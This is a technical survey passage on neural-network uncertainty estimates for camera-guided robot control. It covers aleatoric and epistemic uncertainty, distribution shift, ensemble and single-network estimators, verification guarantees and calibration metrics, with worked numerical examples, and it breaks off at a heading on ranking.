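# Trusting Neural-Network Uncertainty Estimates in Robot Control: Testing, Failure Under Distribution Shift, and Verification

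## What a robot asks of an uncertainty estimate

An uncertainty estimate is a number that accompanies a prediction and should grow with the prediction's likely error. Robots that steer by camera need these estimates because neural networks now handle much of their vision. A network turns each image into a quantity the rest of the robot can use, such as the distance to a wall, and it does so even for images unlike anything in its training data. An *uncertainty estimator* is the method that produces the estimate. One common method trains several networks on the same task and measures how much their answers differ. If the estimate is trustworthy, the robot can slow down or call a person before it acts on a bad prediction.

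Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, used a crash to motivate uncertainty estimation. In May 2016, an assisted driving system was involved in its first fatality after its perception system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. They suggested that a high uncertainty on that prediction might have led to a better decision. For that to happen, the estimate would have had to be high on that particular image, and something in the car would have had to act on it in time.

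### The control loop and its predictors

A camera-guided robot repeats one cycle many times a second. The camera takes an image, and a neural network, the *learned visual predictor*, uses it to compute something the controller needs. The controller is an algorithm that chooses an action, such as a steering angle or joint speed. The robot then moves, which changes what the camera sees next. Errors can therefore compound. For example, a car that drifts left after one bad prediction takes its next image from further left, where its training data may be thinner. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, therefore argue for judging the whole robot, since a network's accuracy on independently sampled images doesn't account for this feedback. They describe two layouts. A delivery drone might have separate modules for perception, predicting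 what others will do, planning and low-level control, while a household robot arm might run end to end, with one network from observation to action.

The predictor may output a *state estimate*, such as the robot's position. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) built a network that finds the corners and markings of a runway in an image and gives a standard deviation for each coordinate. A solver then looks for the aircraft position and orientation that best explain those points. It can give less weight to points with large standard deviations, so the uncertainty affects the state estimate itself as well as any later warning.

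Other predictors forecast a collision directly, without predicting the robot's future state. The one in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (2017) takes the robot's current state, an image and a sequence of planned controls, and returns the probability of a crash within that sequence. A cautious version raises the probability when the network's output has a high variance. The result depends on where in the network one measures the variance, because the last step squashes a raw score into the range from 0 to 1. The squashing function is nearly flat at both ends, so raw scores of −8 and −4 become probabilities of 0.03% and 1.8%. When an image looks safe, a large variance in the raw score therefore almost disappears in the probability.

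A *world model* compresses each image into a vector, the *latent state*, and predicts how that vector will change after an action, so a controller can simulate actions before taking any. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows how this can go wrong. A simulated car has to avoid a grey circle and a purple rectangle, but the training data contain no case of the car entering the rectangle. When the world model predicts the result of driving into it, the car "teleports", meaning that the next predicted latent state puts it somewhere safe. A controller that relies on the model would therefore treat the path as safe.

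### Noise, ignorance and changed conditions

*Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noise or chance in the world, and more training data would not remove it. Kendall and Gal give the example of a photograph of a featureless wall. The image has no depth cues, so a network that estimates depth should give a wide spread however many walls it has trained on. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. For example, a self-driving car trained without traffic cones has epistemic uncertainty about the first one it encounters, and training on cones would help. The distinction matters for a controller in an unfamiliar environment because, as Kendall and Gal point out, aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify inputs from outside the training data.

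Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric (due to chance) or epistemic (due to lack of knowledge) can depend on what is measured. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which looks like pure chance until somebody measures the coin's full physical state. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, treat the split as a modelling convention that depends on the chosen model and inputs. For example, uncertainty about the distance to the blank wall is irreducible with a single camera, but a laser rangefinder can measure it.

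Whether more data reduces epistemic uncertainty depends on where the data come from. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a small example. All the training data come from place 0, where the labels are fair coin flips. In place 1, the label equals a hidden bit that has no effect on anything in place 0. The label in place 1 therefore starts with one bit of uncertainty, all of it due to lack of knowledge. No amount of data from place 0 reduces this uncertainty, but one observation in place 1 removes it. In a noisy version where a fraction η of the training data comes from place 1, the number of samples needed grows as 1/η. Similarly, a million more images from carpeted corridors may teach a robot car nothing about glass doors.

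A *distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions that produced the training or calibration data and those the robot meets in use. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a drone that flies at night with a vision model trained on daytime images. Researchers call the night images *out-of-distribution*, though Sinha and colleagues note that the term has no generally accepted precise definition. They add that a network can also fail without any shift, on inputs so rare that a finite training set barely contains them.

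Stopping whenever an image looks unfamiliar is a poor rule for a robot, as McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018) explain in *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*. If a ground robot is trained in buildings with white ceilings and then put in one with black ceilings, a detector of unusual images may raise the alarm in every room, even though the ceiling does not affect whether the robot hits anything. An unfamiliar obstacle on the floor does matter, because the robot could hit it.

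The reverse mistake, treating a familiar input as safe, is as easy to make. A wall half a metre ahead may be the most familiar image in the training set, but the robot is still about to hit it. World models add a subtler case. The safe place to which Seo's simulated car teleports is familiar, so a detector that checks only the predicted latent state would not flag it. Seo and colleagues therefore measure the uncertainty of the transition, meaning the current latent state together with the action. The controller needs an estimate of how wrong the prediction might be about whatever matters for the next action, and the strangeness of the image is at best a clue to that.

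### A stopping rule in numbers

Suppose a robot car's predictor outputs a mean *m* and a standard deviation *s* for the time to collision, in seconds, if the car carries on as planned. The car stops and asks for help when

*m* − 2*s* < 2.

The rule is based on one that McAllister and colleagues tested on simulated and recorded drives of a small car. In their rule, the multiplier of *s* was adjustable; the multiplier of 2 and the figures below are illustrative.

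With a predicted time to the crash of *m* = 3.0 and an uncertainty of *s* = 0.3, the left side is 2.4 and the car keeps driving. If only the uncertainty changes, to *s* = 0.8, the left side falls to 1.4 and the car stops.

If the true times follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) centered on 3.0 seconds with a spread of 0.8, but the network reports a spread of 0.3, the car computes 2.4 seconds and drives on. The table compares this case with the other combinations, all with *m* = 3.0.

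| True spread | Reported *s* | *m* − 2*s* | The car | True chance of a collision within 2 seconds if it continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.4 | drives on | 0.04% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 | stops | 10.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.4 | drives on | 10.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.4 | stops | 0.04% |

If the network reports 0.3 when it should report 0.8, the car accepts a risk about 250 times larger than the one it calculates. A hazard that the system treats as safe is a *miss*. Reporting 0.8 when the value should be 0.3 produces a *false alarm*, a safe situation that the system treats as hazardous. False alarms waste time and frustrate the people who respond to them.

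No single multiplier can correct an estimator whose numbers are right on familiar images and too small on unfamiliar ones. If the network always reported three-eighths of the true spread, the designers could raise the multiplier to 5.33, which would turn the reported 0.3 into a margin of 1.6 seconds, so the car would stop as it should. But the same multiplier also stops the car on every image where 0.3 was correct and *m* was 3.0. Valentin and colleagues warn that unfamiliar conditions may likewise lead their landing system to make predictions that are highly confident and badly wrong.

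The 2 on the right-hand side stands for the time that a person or a braking system needs to respond. An alarm that comes later than that is useless, even if it is correct. Late alarms are part of a current investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-only driver-assistance system. FSD includes a "degradation detection system" meant to detect when the cameras' view is poor. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reviewed crashes in poor visibility. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that the detector missed common conditions such as glare, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. The agency counts nine incidents, one of them fatal. Tesla's own analysis found that an updated detector may have affected three of the nine.

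The inquiry is now an engineering analysis, which Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026) describes as a required step before NHTSA can seek a recall. The inquiry was still open on July 2, when NHTSA asked Tesla for more information in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). NHTSA is investigating these concerns and has not so far found a defect. Tesla's detector may not work like the estimators in research papers, but it has the same job.

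### Three kinds of claim

Evidence that *s* deserves trust comes in three forms, which are easy to confuse because papers use the same words ("safe", "reliable", "calibrated") for all of them.

A *score on a dataset* describes what happened on a finite list of images. For example, a score for the car might be that the true time to collision fell below *m* − 2*s* in 2.4% of 10,000 test images from building B. Wrong labels or a counting error would make this claim false, but a crash in building C would not, so the score does not show that the car is safe there. Valentin and colleagues report well-calibrated uncertainties on a dataset of runway images, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the events occur, but they expect this to hold only for data on which the model generalises well. The results for McAllister's car are also scores. In 2018 that team wrote that their method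 had no theoretical guarantee, and that they knew of no earlier method for neural networks and camera images that had one.

A *guarantee with a stated probability* is a theorem about random draws. For the car, it states that if the next image comes from the same source as the calibration images, the true time to collision will exceed the reported lower bound with a probability of at least 95%. This probability is taken over the draw of both the calibration data and the new case, so it describes a long-run frequency and need not hold in any particular corridor. For example, all the failures could occur in front of the same glass door. One crash does not refute the guarantee, but a failure rate well above 5% over many fresh draws would be strong evidence against it.

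The weak point of such a guarantee is usually its assumption. Conformal calibration, which sets a threshold from ranked errors on held-out data, assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that reordering the calibration cases and the new case does not change their joint probability. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) notes that out-of-distribution data are not exchangeable with the calibration set. The 95% guarantee can therefore fail when the car enters a new building, which is when its owner most wants to rely on it.

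A *proof for every input in a defined set* establishes a claim about all of those inputs without sampling test cases. It might show that the predicted time is off by at most half a second for every image the camera could take within five centimetres of a given spot, including images nobody has taken. A single counterexample in the set would make the claim false. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) takes this approach. It bounds the value of each pixel under a given set of geometric changes to the scene, then carries those bounds through the controller and the robot's dynamics to bound the robot's future states.

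*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) covers a whole set of starting states by dividing it into cells and analysing each one. A learned model stands in for the camera, so the guarantee covers only the images that model can generate. If the real camera produces any other image, the theorem is still true but does not protect the robot. A proof is therefore not always more useful than a test score. For example, a modest test in fog gives some evidence about performance in fog, which a theorem about five centimetres of camera movement does not.

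Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) explain in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* that a guarantee established on a model and its data carries over to the actual robot only if certain assumptions hold for the robot and its surroundings. One of their examples is "no distribution shift". They collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance published between 2014 and 2024. They found that authors often underspecified their assumptions about sensing and perception and rarely stated what they assumed about the neural networks.

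## Choosing an estimator and knowing what it measures

The *s* in a robot's stopping rule can be calculated in very different ways. Some methods measure how much plausible networks disagree about an image, some measure how far the image lies from the training data, and others predict the error directly. What a small *s* means therefore depends on the method, and each method relies on its own assumption.

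### Averaging over many networks

Training normally produces one setting of a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Many other settings would fit the same training data about as well, and they may give different answers on an unfamiliar image. A Bayesian neural network takes these alternatives into account. It gives each setting *w* a probability based on the training data *D*, and averages the predictions accordingly:

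*p*(*y* | *x*, *D*) = ∫ *p*(*y* | *x*, *w*) *p*(*w* | *D*) d*w*

Here *x* is the image and *y* is the quantity to predict. If the well-fitting settings give different predictions for *x*, the averaged prediction spreads out. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of useful size, so practical methods average over a limited number of settings.

*Variational inference* replaces each weight with a bell curve. Training adjusts the center and width of every curve so that together they approximate *p*(*w* | *D*). At run time, the robot draws several sets of weights, runs the image through the network with each set, and measures the spread of the answers. The method doubles the number of trainable parameters and requires one pass per draw. The true distribution over weights has many separate peaks, each a different solution to the task, and the approximation usually covers only one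 of them. Gillis and Trappenberg say this is why the method underestimates epistemic uncertainty, and drawing more samples from the same peak doesn't help.

*Monte Carlo dropout* is simpler. Dropout switches off a random fraction of the network's units at each training step. If the designer leaves it on at run time, repeated passes over one image give different answers, and their variance is the uncertainty estimate. The method works on any network trained with dropout, without retraining. However, it also stays near one peak, and the size of the estimate depends on the dropout rate, which designers often choose for other reasons.

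The separately trained networks of a *deep ensemble* start from different random weights and tend to end up at different peaks. Gillis and Trappenberg consider this the main reason why ensembles have outperformed less computationally demanding approximations in most benchmarks. Five members are common, and adding more brings little improvement, but even five need five times as much storage and computation as a single network, in both training and use. Sharing weights reduces these demands but can remove the disagreement that the method relies on. In BatchEnsemble, for example, the members share most of their weights and behave almost like a single network.

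*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) proves that an ensemble's average is a Bayesian average, which gives ensembles a formal justification they had seemed to lack. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each setting of the network's weights by how well that setting fits the data. If the prior includes only settings that fit equally well, their relative probabilities stay the same. A prior that puts equal probability on five best-fitting networks therefore gives the same average as an ensemble of those five. This prior is unusual because it comes from the training data.

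The theorem also applies to an "ensemble" of one best-fitting network, where disagreement is always zero. It therefore justifies the averaging but gives no reason to expect that five networks will disagree enough in a new building, since they may all have learned the same mistake.

### Separating noise from disagreement

A controller may need to know whether a spread-out prediction comes from noise or from disagreement. For a prediction among a few outcomes, such as crash or no crash, entropy can separate the two. The entropy of a prediction *p* is

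*H*(*p*) = −Σ *p*(*c*) log₂ *p*(*c*),

summed over the outcomes *c*. It is 0 bits when one outcome is certain and 1 bit for a fair coin.

Let *p*₁, …, *p*ₘ be the predictions of *m* ensemble members and *p̄* their average. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one member is from the average:

KL(*p*ᵢ ‖ *p̄*) = Σ *p*ᵢ(*c*) log₂ [*p*ᵢ(*c*) / *p̄*(*c*)].

The logarithm of the fraction splits into two parts. The part with log₂ *p*ᵢ(*c*) is the member's entropy with a minus sign. The part with log₂ *p̄*(*c*), averaged over all members, gives the entropy of *p̄*, because the members' probabilities average to *p̄*(*c*). The average divergence is therefore *H*(*p̄*) minus the average of the members' entropies. Rearranged, this becomes

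total entropy *H*(*p̄*) = average member entropy + average disagreement.

Researchers use the average entropy of the ensemble members' predictions as the aleatoric part of the uncertainty and the disagreement between members as the epistemic part. The table shows this split for two members that each predict the probability of a crash.

| Members' predictions | Average | Total entropy (bits) | Average member entropy (bits) | Disagreement (bits) |
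|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 90% and 10% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 20% and 2% | 11% | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.07 |

Two ensemble members that both predict 50% have the same average as two that predict 90% and 10%. Splitting the total uncertainty into the members' average uncertainty and their disagreement distinguishes the two cases. However, when one member predicts a 20% chance of a crash and the other predicts 2%, the disagreement is only 0.07 bits, even though a tenfold difference in risk matters a great deal for control.

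Gillis and Trappenberg describe a similar criticism, that the measure stays low when members give broad but different predictions. One alternative, the average divergence between every pair of members, responds more strongly but can become very large when one member gives an outcome almost no probability. The Jensen–Shannon version avoids this by staying between 0 and 1 bit. A controller with a fixed risk limit can also compare that limit with the highest probability given by any member.

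The algebra doesn't guarantee that the two parts match actual noise and the model's actual ignorance. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that gives many X-rays a 50% chance of requiring a cast. The X-rays may all be ambiguous, or half may clearly require a cast and half clearly not, and the model fails to tell them apart. With one label per X-ray, both situations produce the same even mix of labels. A second, independent label would distinguish them, because the two labels would often differ on ambiguous X-rays but never on clear ones.

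Ahdritz and colleagues proved that if a model is *higher-order calibrated*, its aleatoric estimate is right on average over all inputs that receive the same prediction. A model is higher-order calibrated when the mixture of probabilities it predicts matches the true mixture across those inputs. Checking this requires several independent labels per input, but a robot's logs rarely contain a second label because each drive past an obstacle has only one outcome.

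### Ensembles that predict Gaussians

When the output is a number, each ensemble member can give a mean and a variance. The total variance is the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means. For example, suppose two members predict times to collision of 2.6 and 3.6 seconds, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. The mean *m* is 3.1 and the total variance is 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34, so *s* is about 0.58. If the car stops when *m* − 2*s* < 2, it stops here, because 3.1 − 1.17 = 1.93. If it ignored the disagreement between the members, *s* would be 0.3 and *m* − 2*s* would be 2.5, so it would drive on.

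The variance of the means doesn't depend on how wide each member's prediction is. A gap of one second is striking when both standard deviations are 0.3 and unremarkable when both are 1. The *Jensen–Rényi divergence* takes this into account. Like the disagreement term above, it is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members. Ordinary entropy has no exact formula for a mixture of Gaussians, so the usual version substitutes the quadratic Rényi entropy,

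*H*₂(*p*) = −log₂ ∫ *p*(*y*)² d*y*.

Squaring a mixture of Gaussians gives a sum of products of two Gaussians, and each product has a known integral. For *m* members with means *μ*ᵢ and covariances *C*ᵢ, the divergence is

JR = −log₂ [ (1/*m*²) Σᵢ Σⱼ *N*(*μ*ᵢ; *μ*ⱼ, *C*ᵢ + *C*ⱼ) ] − (1/*m*) Σᵢ *H*₂(*p*ᵢ),

where *N*(*a*; *b*, *C*) is the height at *a* of a Gaussian with mean *b* and covariance *C*. For two members that predict a single number with the same standard deviation *σ* and means a distance *d* apart, this simplifies to

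JR = 1 − log₂(1 + e^(−*d*²/4*σ*²)).

With a gap of one second, the divergence is 0.91 bits for *σ* = 0.3 and 0.17 bits for *σ* = 1, while the variance of the means is 0.25 in both cases. The divergence also gives one number for a whole vector, which suits world models, where each ensemble member predicts a Gaussian over the next latent state.

The formula has two weaknesses. With equal widths, the score levels off at log₂ *m*, so at *σ* = 0.3 it is nearly the same for a gap of two seconds as for one of twenty. The score can also become negative when the members' widths differ. With two members and one output, this happens whenever one Gaussian is more than about 14 times as wide as the other, however far apart the means are. In a latent state with 32 dimensions, the score becomes negative if one member's standard deviations are all only 9% larger than the other's, because the differences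 multiply across dimensions. Designers can avoid negative scores by giving all members the same fixed width.

### Distance from the training data

A designer can also get a warning from a single network by measuring how unusual each image is. A *density score* does this using the network's features, the numbers in one of its last layers. The designer fits a simple distribution, such as a mixture of Gaussians, to the features of the training images. At run time, an image counts as unfamiliar if its features fall in a region of low density. This takes one pass through the network and a small extra calculation.

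Density scores work only if the features keep unfamiliar images apart from familiar ones, and ordinary training doesn't ensure this. For example, a network that estimates free space may discard the faint reflections that distinguish a glass door from an open doorway. The two images then have nearly the same features, so the glass door looks familiar. Researchers call this *feature collapse*. A training constraint called spectral normalization reduces it by making the network roughly preserve distances between inputs, but Gillis and Trappenberg warn that the reliability of such single-network estimates is sensitive to architecture and training choices.

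A *reconstruction score* uses a second network, an autoencoder, to compress an image and rebuild it. Designers train the autoencoder on familiar images and treat a large difference between the original and rebuilt images as a warning. The method assumes that the autoencoder rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, but a plain wall in a new color may be easy to rebuild even though no training image resembles it. Averaging the error over all pixels can also hide a small hazard, since an obstacle of 20 by 20 pixels covers only 0.6% of a 256 by 256 image. A new carpet, by contrast, raises the error everywhere. Neither a density score nor a reconstruction score distinguishes a harmless novelty, such as a black ceiling, from a dangerous one.

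### Networks that predict their own uncertainty

The simplest way to estimate noise is to train a network to output a variance *s*² alongside its prediction. For an example with error *e*, the standard loss is

½ ln *s*² + *e*² / (2*s*²).

For a fixed error, the loss is smallest at *s*² = *e*². Over many similar images, *s*² approaches their average squared error, so it includes noise and any mistakes the network keeps making on those images. Computing *s* adds almost no run time, but training does not determine *s* on images unlike the training data. Gillis and Trappenberg also note that a large *s*² weakens the correction to the prediction during training, so the network may keep a large variance on difficult images instead of improving its predictions there.

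*Evidential networks* are meant to capture epistemic uncertainty in a single pass. For each possible outcome, the network outputs a positive number that works roughly like a count of supporting examples. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution over the outcome probabilities. Counts of 1 and 1 for "crash" and "no crash" give a 50% prediction with almost no evidence behind it, while counts of 50 and 50 give the same prediction with a lot of evidence.

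The published objections concern whether those counts mean anything. Gillis and Trappenberg list three weaknesses: the results are sensitive to the penalty that limits the evidence during training, the scale of the evidence is hard to calibrate, and the networks tend to be overconfident on inputs far from the training data. Ahdritz and colleagues' X-ray argument explains part of the problem. A single label has a probability of one half whether the counts are 1 and 1 or 50 and 50, so one label per image cannot show which pair is right. The penalty therefore largely determines the amount of evidence.

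Some variants reduce the overconfidence by training on examples of unfamiliar images or by adding a density model. The first method works only to the extent that the examples resemble the unfamiliar images the robot later encounters.

A more direct approach is to train a second network to predict the first one's error. DEUP (Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction) does this using errors collected after the main predictor is trained. The second network's predictions are useful if errors in new conditions follow the same pattern as the collected ones.

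In *DADEE*, Ataei and Dhiman (2024) compared a simplified version of DEUP with methods that measure disagreement between models. They used a small curve-fitting problem and controlled where the training data lay. The table gives each method's calibration error, which measures how far the stated confidence levels are from the observed frequencies, so lower is better. The anchored ensemble pulls each member towards its own random set of weights, which keeps the members different.

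| Method | Error near the training data | Error away from it |
|---|---|---|
| DEUP (simplified) | 0.067 | 0.238 |
| Anchored ensemble | 0.491 | 0.196 |
| Plain ensemble | 0.544 | 0.474 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.285 | 0.510 |
| DADEE (DEUP and anchored ensemble) | 0.066 | 0.080 |

Ataei and Dhiman concluded that the two approaches complement each other, because disagreement is accurate only away from the training data and direct error prediction only near it. A plausible explanation is that the ensemble members agree near the data, so their disagreement misses the remaining noise. A network trained on errors learns that noise, but it has no training examples away from the data.

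However, their results support the conclusion mainly for anchored ensembles. Away from the data, plain ensembles and dropout did worse than DEUP. DADEE, which combines DEUP with an anchored ensemble, did best overall and also led to a safer robot controller in simulation. The networks in the curve-fitting test had only a few hundred weights each, so the result is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a modern vision model.

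### Estimates for large models

Ensembles of large robot models take a lot of compute. A video model that predicts what a robot's camera will show after a sequence of actions can have billions of parameters. In *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025) instead attached a smaller network to such a model. Their method, C3, uses the video model's internal features and the robot's planned actions to output, for each small part of the compressed video, the probability that the prediction error is below a threshold *ε*. In the most flexible version, the user chooses *ε* at run time. The output can be displayed as a heatmap over the predicted video, and in several examples it highlighted hallucinated objects, such as a carrot that appeared from nowhere.

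C3 learns these probabilities with a *proper scoring rule*, a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the stated probability is the true one. One example is the Brier score, (*q* − *y*)², where *q* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the part was accurate and 0 otherwise. If similar parts are accurate 70% of the time, the expected penalty is 0.7(1 − *q*)² + 0.3*q*², which is lowest at *q* = 0.7, so exaggerating confidence increases it. This guarantees correct probabilities only if training finds the best possible solution, and only for data like the training data.

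On held-out videos from DROID, a large dataset of robot manipulation, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 7 percentage points. Mei and colleagues also recorded 50 runs with a real robot arm after changing the background, lighting, clutter or target objects, or attaching a towel or toy to the gripper. On these runs, the average gap was 10 points, and the largest gap in any confidence range was 17.

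These are good results for a shifted test, but the confidence was only weakly correlated with the size of the error (−0.15 on DROID, where −1 would be ideal). Most parts of a robot video change little and are easy to predict, so the average can look good even if the estimate is poor around the gripper. In a separate comparison, the variance across several videos generated by the same model tracked the error slightly better than C3's confidence did (a correlation of 0.42, compared with −0.36), but generating the extra videos took more computation.

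*Vision-language-action policies* are large models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Many of them can produce different movements for the same image by starting from different random noise. The spread mostly shows how many ways the policy has of doing the task. To measure uncertainty about the model instead, Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, keep the noise fixed and change the weights slightly. To a weight matrix *W* with *d* inputs they add

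Δ*W* = (*σ* / √*d*) *A B*ᵀ,

where *A* and *B* are narrow matrices of random numbers and *σ* sets the strength. The narrow matrices make each altered copy cheap to store. The robot follows the original policy, while four altered copies also predict its movements, and the variance among all five predictions is the uncertainty estimate.

Lee and Har tested this on 6,000 simulated runs with moved objects, altered scenes or changed object appearances. They measured the chance that a failed run receives a higher score than a successful one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. This chance averaged 0.87, compared with 0.81 for sampling different movements. Using only one altered copy gave 0.85.

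The method needs no training, but the best strength varies widely. It was 0.6 for one policy in simulation, 0.05 for another, and 0.1 on a real robot. At a strength of 0.3, the score on the real robot was 0.40, worse than guessing. Lee and Har chose the strength for the real robot using 30 earlier runs, ten of them failures, so a team needs some recorded failures before it can use the method well.

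In the final test on that robot, a black cup replaced the green one from training. A novelty detector scored 0.95, compared with 0.86 for the altered weights. The same type of detector had scored from 0.54 to 0.97 in simulation. Lee and Har suggest that novelty may be a better sign of failure when the robot has only one task.

Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, measure novelty without altering the policy. They store the policy's features for images from its training demonstrations and compare each new image with them. The similarity of two feature vectors at distance *r* is *k* = e^(−*r*²/2*ℓ*²), where *ℓ* sets how quickly similarity fades. With one stored example, the uncertainty is

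*u* = 1 − *k*² / (1 + *λ*),

where *λ* is a small constant. With *λ* = 0.001, *u* is 0.001 at the stored example, 0.63 at a distance of *ℓ* and 0.98 at 2*ℓ*. With many examples, a matrix formula does the same while accounting for similarities among the stored examples. The formula is the variance of a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model of unknown functions. It uses no information about whether the policy succeeded.

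Keller and colleagues tested two versions on ten simulated household tasks. The faster version scored 500 starting situations in 0.8 minutes of GPU time. The other, which measures disagreement between two separately trained policies, took 38.8 minutes, plus the time to train the second policy. Both versions ranked the tasks about equally well by how often the policy failed (rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.75). However, counting the training demonstrations for each task gave 0.82, so a good score on this test mostly reflects how well a version identifies the tasks that the training covered. Within a task, both versions were only slightly better than chance at picking out the failures, at 0.57 and 0.55.

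They did better when Keller and colleagues deliberately changed the camera images or instructions. The lower-compute version scored 0.76 within tasks and the two-policy ensemble 0.75. But unfamiliar inputs were not always dangerous, since mild image noise raised the novelty score for the wrist camera without any observed loss of success. The lower-compute version also failed to detect a three-centimetre error in the arm's reported position, although a separate detector that used only the robot's own measurements detected it. All of these results come from one small policy in simulation.

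### Making the choice

For a predictor small enough to run five times per image, an ensemble whose members also output variances is a sensible default, because it measures both noise and disagreement among members. For a large policy, a novelty score takes little enough compute to run alongside a disagreement score. Keller and colleagues found that within a task the two scores often flag different situations, but they could not tell from their data which score's selections were more useful.

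| Estimator | What it measures | What must hold | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational weights | Spread of predictions, usually around one solution | The approximation covers the plausible networks | Twice the parameters; one pass per sample |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Sensitivity to removing random units | The dropout rate produces a realistic spread | One pass per sample |
| Deep ensemble | Disagreement, plus noise if members output variances | Members differ where the data leave the answer open | Training, memory and passes multiplied by the number of members |
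| Feature density | Distance from the training data | Features keep unfamiliar images apart from familiar ones | One pass and a small calculation |
| Reconstruction error | Difficulty of rebuilding the image | Relevant unfamiliar images are harder to rebuild | One extra network |
| Learned variance | Noise and typical error near the training data | New images resemble the training images | Almost none |
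| Evidential network | Evidence assigned to each outcome | The training penalty sets a meaningful scale | One pass |
| Direct error prediction (DEUP) | Expected error | New errors follow the pattern of the collected ones | One extra network |
| C3 (Mei and colleagues) | Probability that each part of a predicted video is accurate | Training reaches the best solution; conditions match the training data | One smaller network attached to the video model |
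| Weight perturbation (Lee and Har) | Sensitivity of movements to small weight changes | The strength suits the policy and the task | One pass per altered copy |
| Kernel variance (Keller and colleagues) | Distance from the training demonstrations | Features preserve the differences that matter for action | Stored features and a small calculation; part of the policy runs again in the costlier version |

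## Scoring an estimator on data and on the robot's decisions

Mei and colleagues found an average gap of 7 points between C3's confidence and its accuracy, which is a measure of *calibration*. Lee and Har's figure of 0.87 measures *ranking*, meaning whether risky cases get higher scores than safe ones. An estimator can be good at one and bad at the other. Even one that is good at both may be of little use to a robot if its alarms come too late or interrupt runs that were going well.

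### Calibration

The most common measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, one sorts *N* predictions into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence *c*ₖ with the fraction *a*ₖ that turned out correct:

ECE = Σₖ (*n*ₖ / *N*) |*c*ₖ − *a*ₖ|,

where *n*ₖ is the number of predictions in bin *k*. Suppose a network makes 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.9, of which 80 are correct, and 100 at 0.6, of which 65 are correct. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, and each bin holds half of the predictions, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.075.

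The ECE ignores the direction of each gap. At 0.9 this network is overconfident, which could cause a crash, while at 0.6 it is underconfident, which is more likely to cause a needless stop. The ECE also depends on how the predictions are binned. If they all went into one wide bin, the average confidence would be 0.75 and the accuracy 0.725, so the ECE would fall to 0.025 even though the predictions are the same.

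A network that gives every prediction a confidence of 0.725 has an ECE of zero on these data. But its confidence never changes, so a controller can't use it to tell a clear corridor from a glass door.

Proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score, also take this into account. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, split the Brier score into two parts:

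Brier score = E[(*q* − *η*)²] + E[*η*(1 − *η*)],

where *q* is the stated probability and *η* is how often the event happens when the network states *q*. The first part measures miscalibration. The second is small only if the predictions sort cases into groups with nearly certain outcomes. For the example network, the parts are 0.00625 and 0.19375, which add up to 0.2. The constant prediction has no miscalibration and scores 0.725 × 0.275 = 0.1994, so it does slightly better than the network.

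Another proper scoring rule, the *negative log-likelihood*, is −ln of the probability that the network gave to the actual outcome. The penalty for a wrong prediction rises from 2.3 at 90% confidence to 6.9 at 99.9%, while the Brier penalty rises only from 0.81 to 0.998. This rule suits problems where confident mistakes are the main danger, but a few such mistakes can dominate the average.

Designers can often improve calibration after training. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that calibration was getting worse even as networks made fewer classification errors, and that a simple correction called temperature scaling was often the most effective remedy. Temperature scaling rescales the network's raw scores by a single number chosen on held-out data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that this does not change the network's accuracy.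 One number can't fully correct the example above, where 0.9 should go down to 0.8 and 0.6 should go up to 0.65, but adding a second number that shifts all the scores would correct both.

### Ranking

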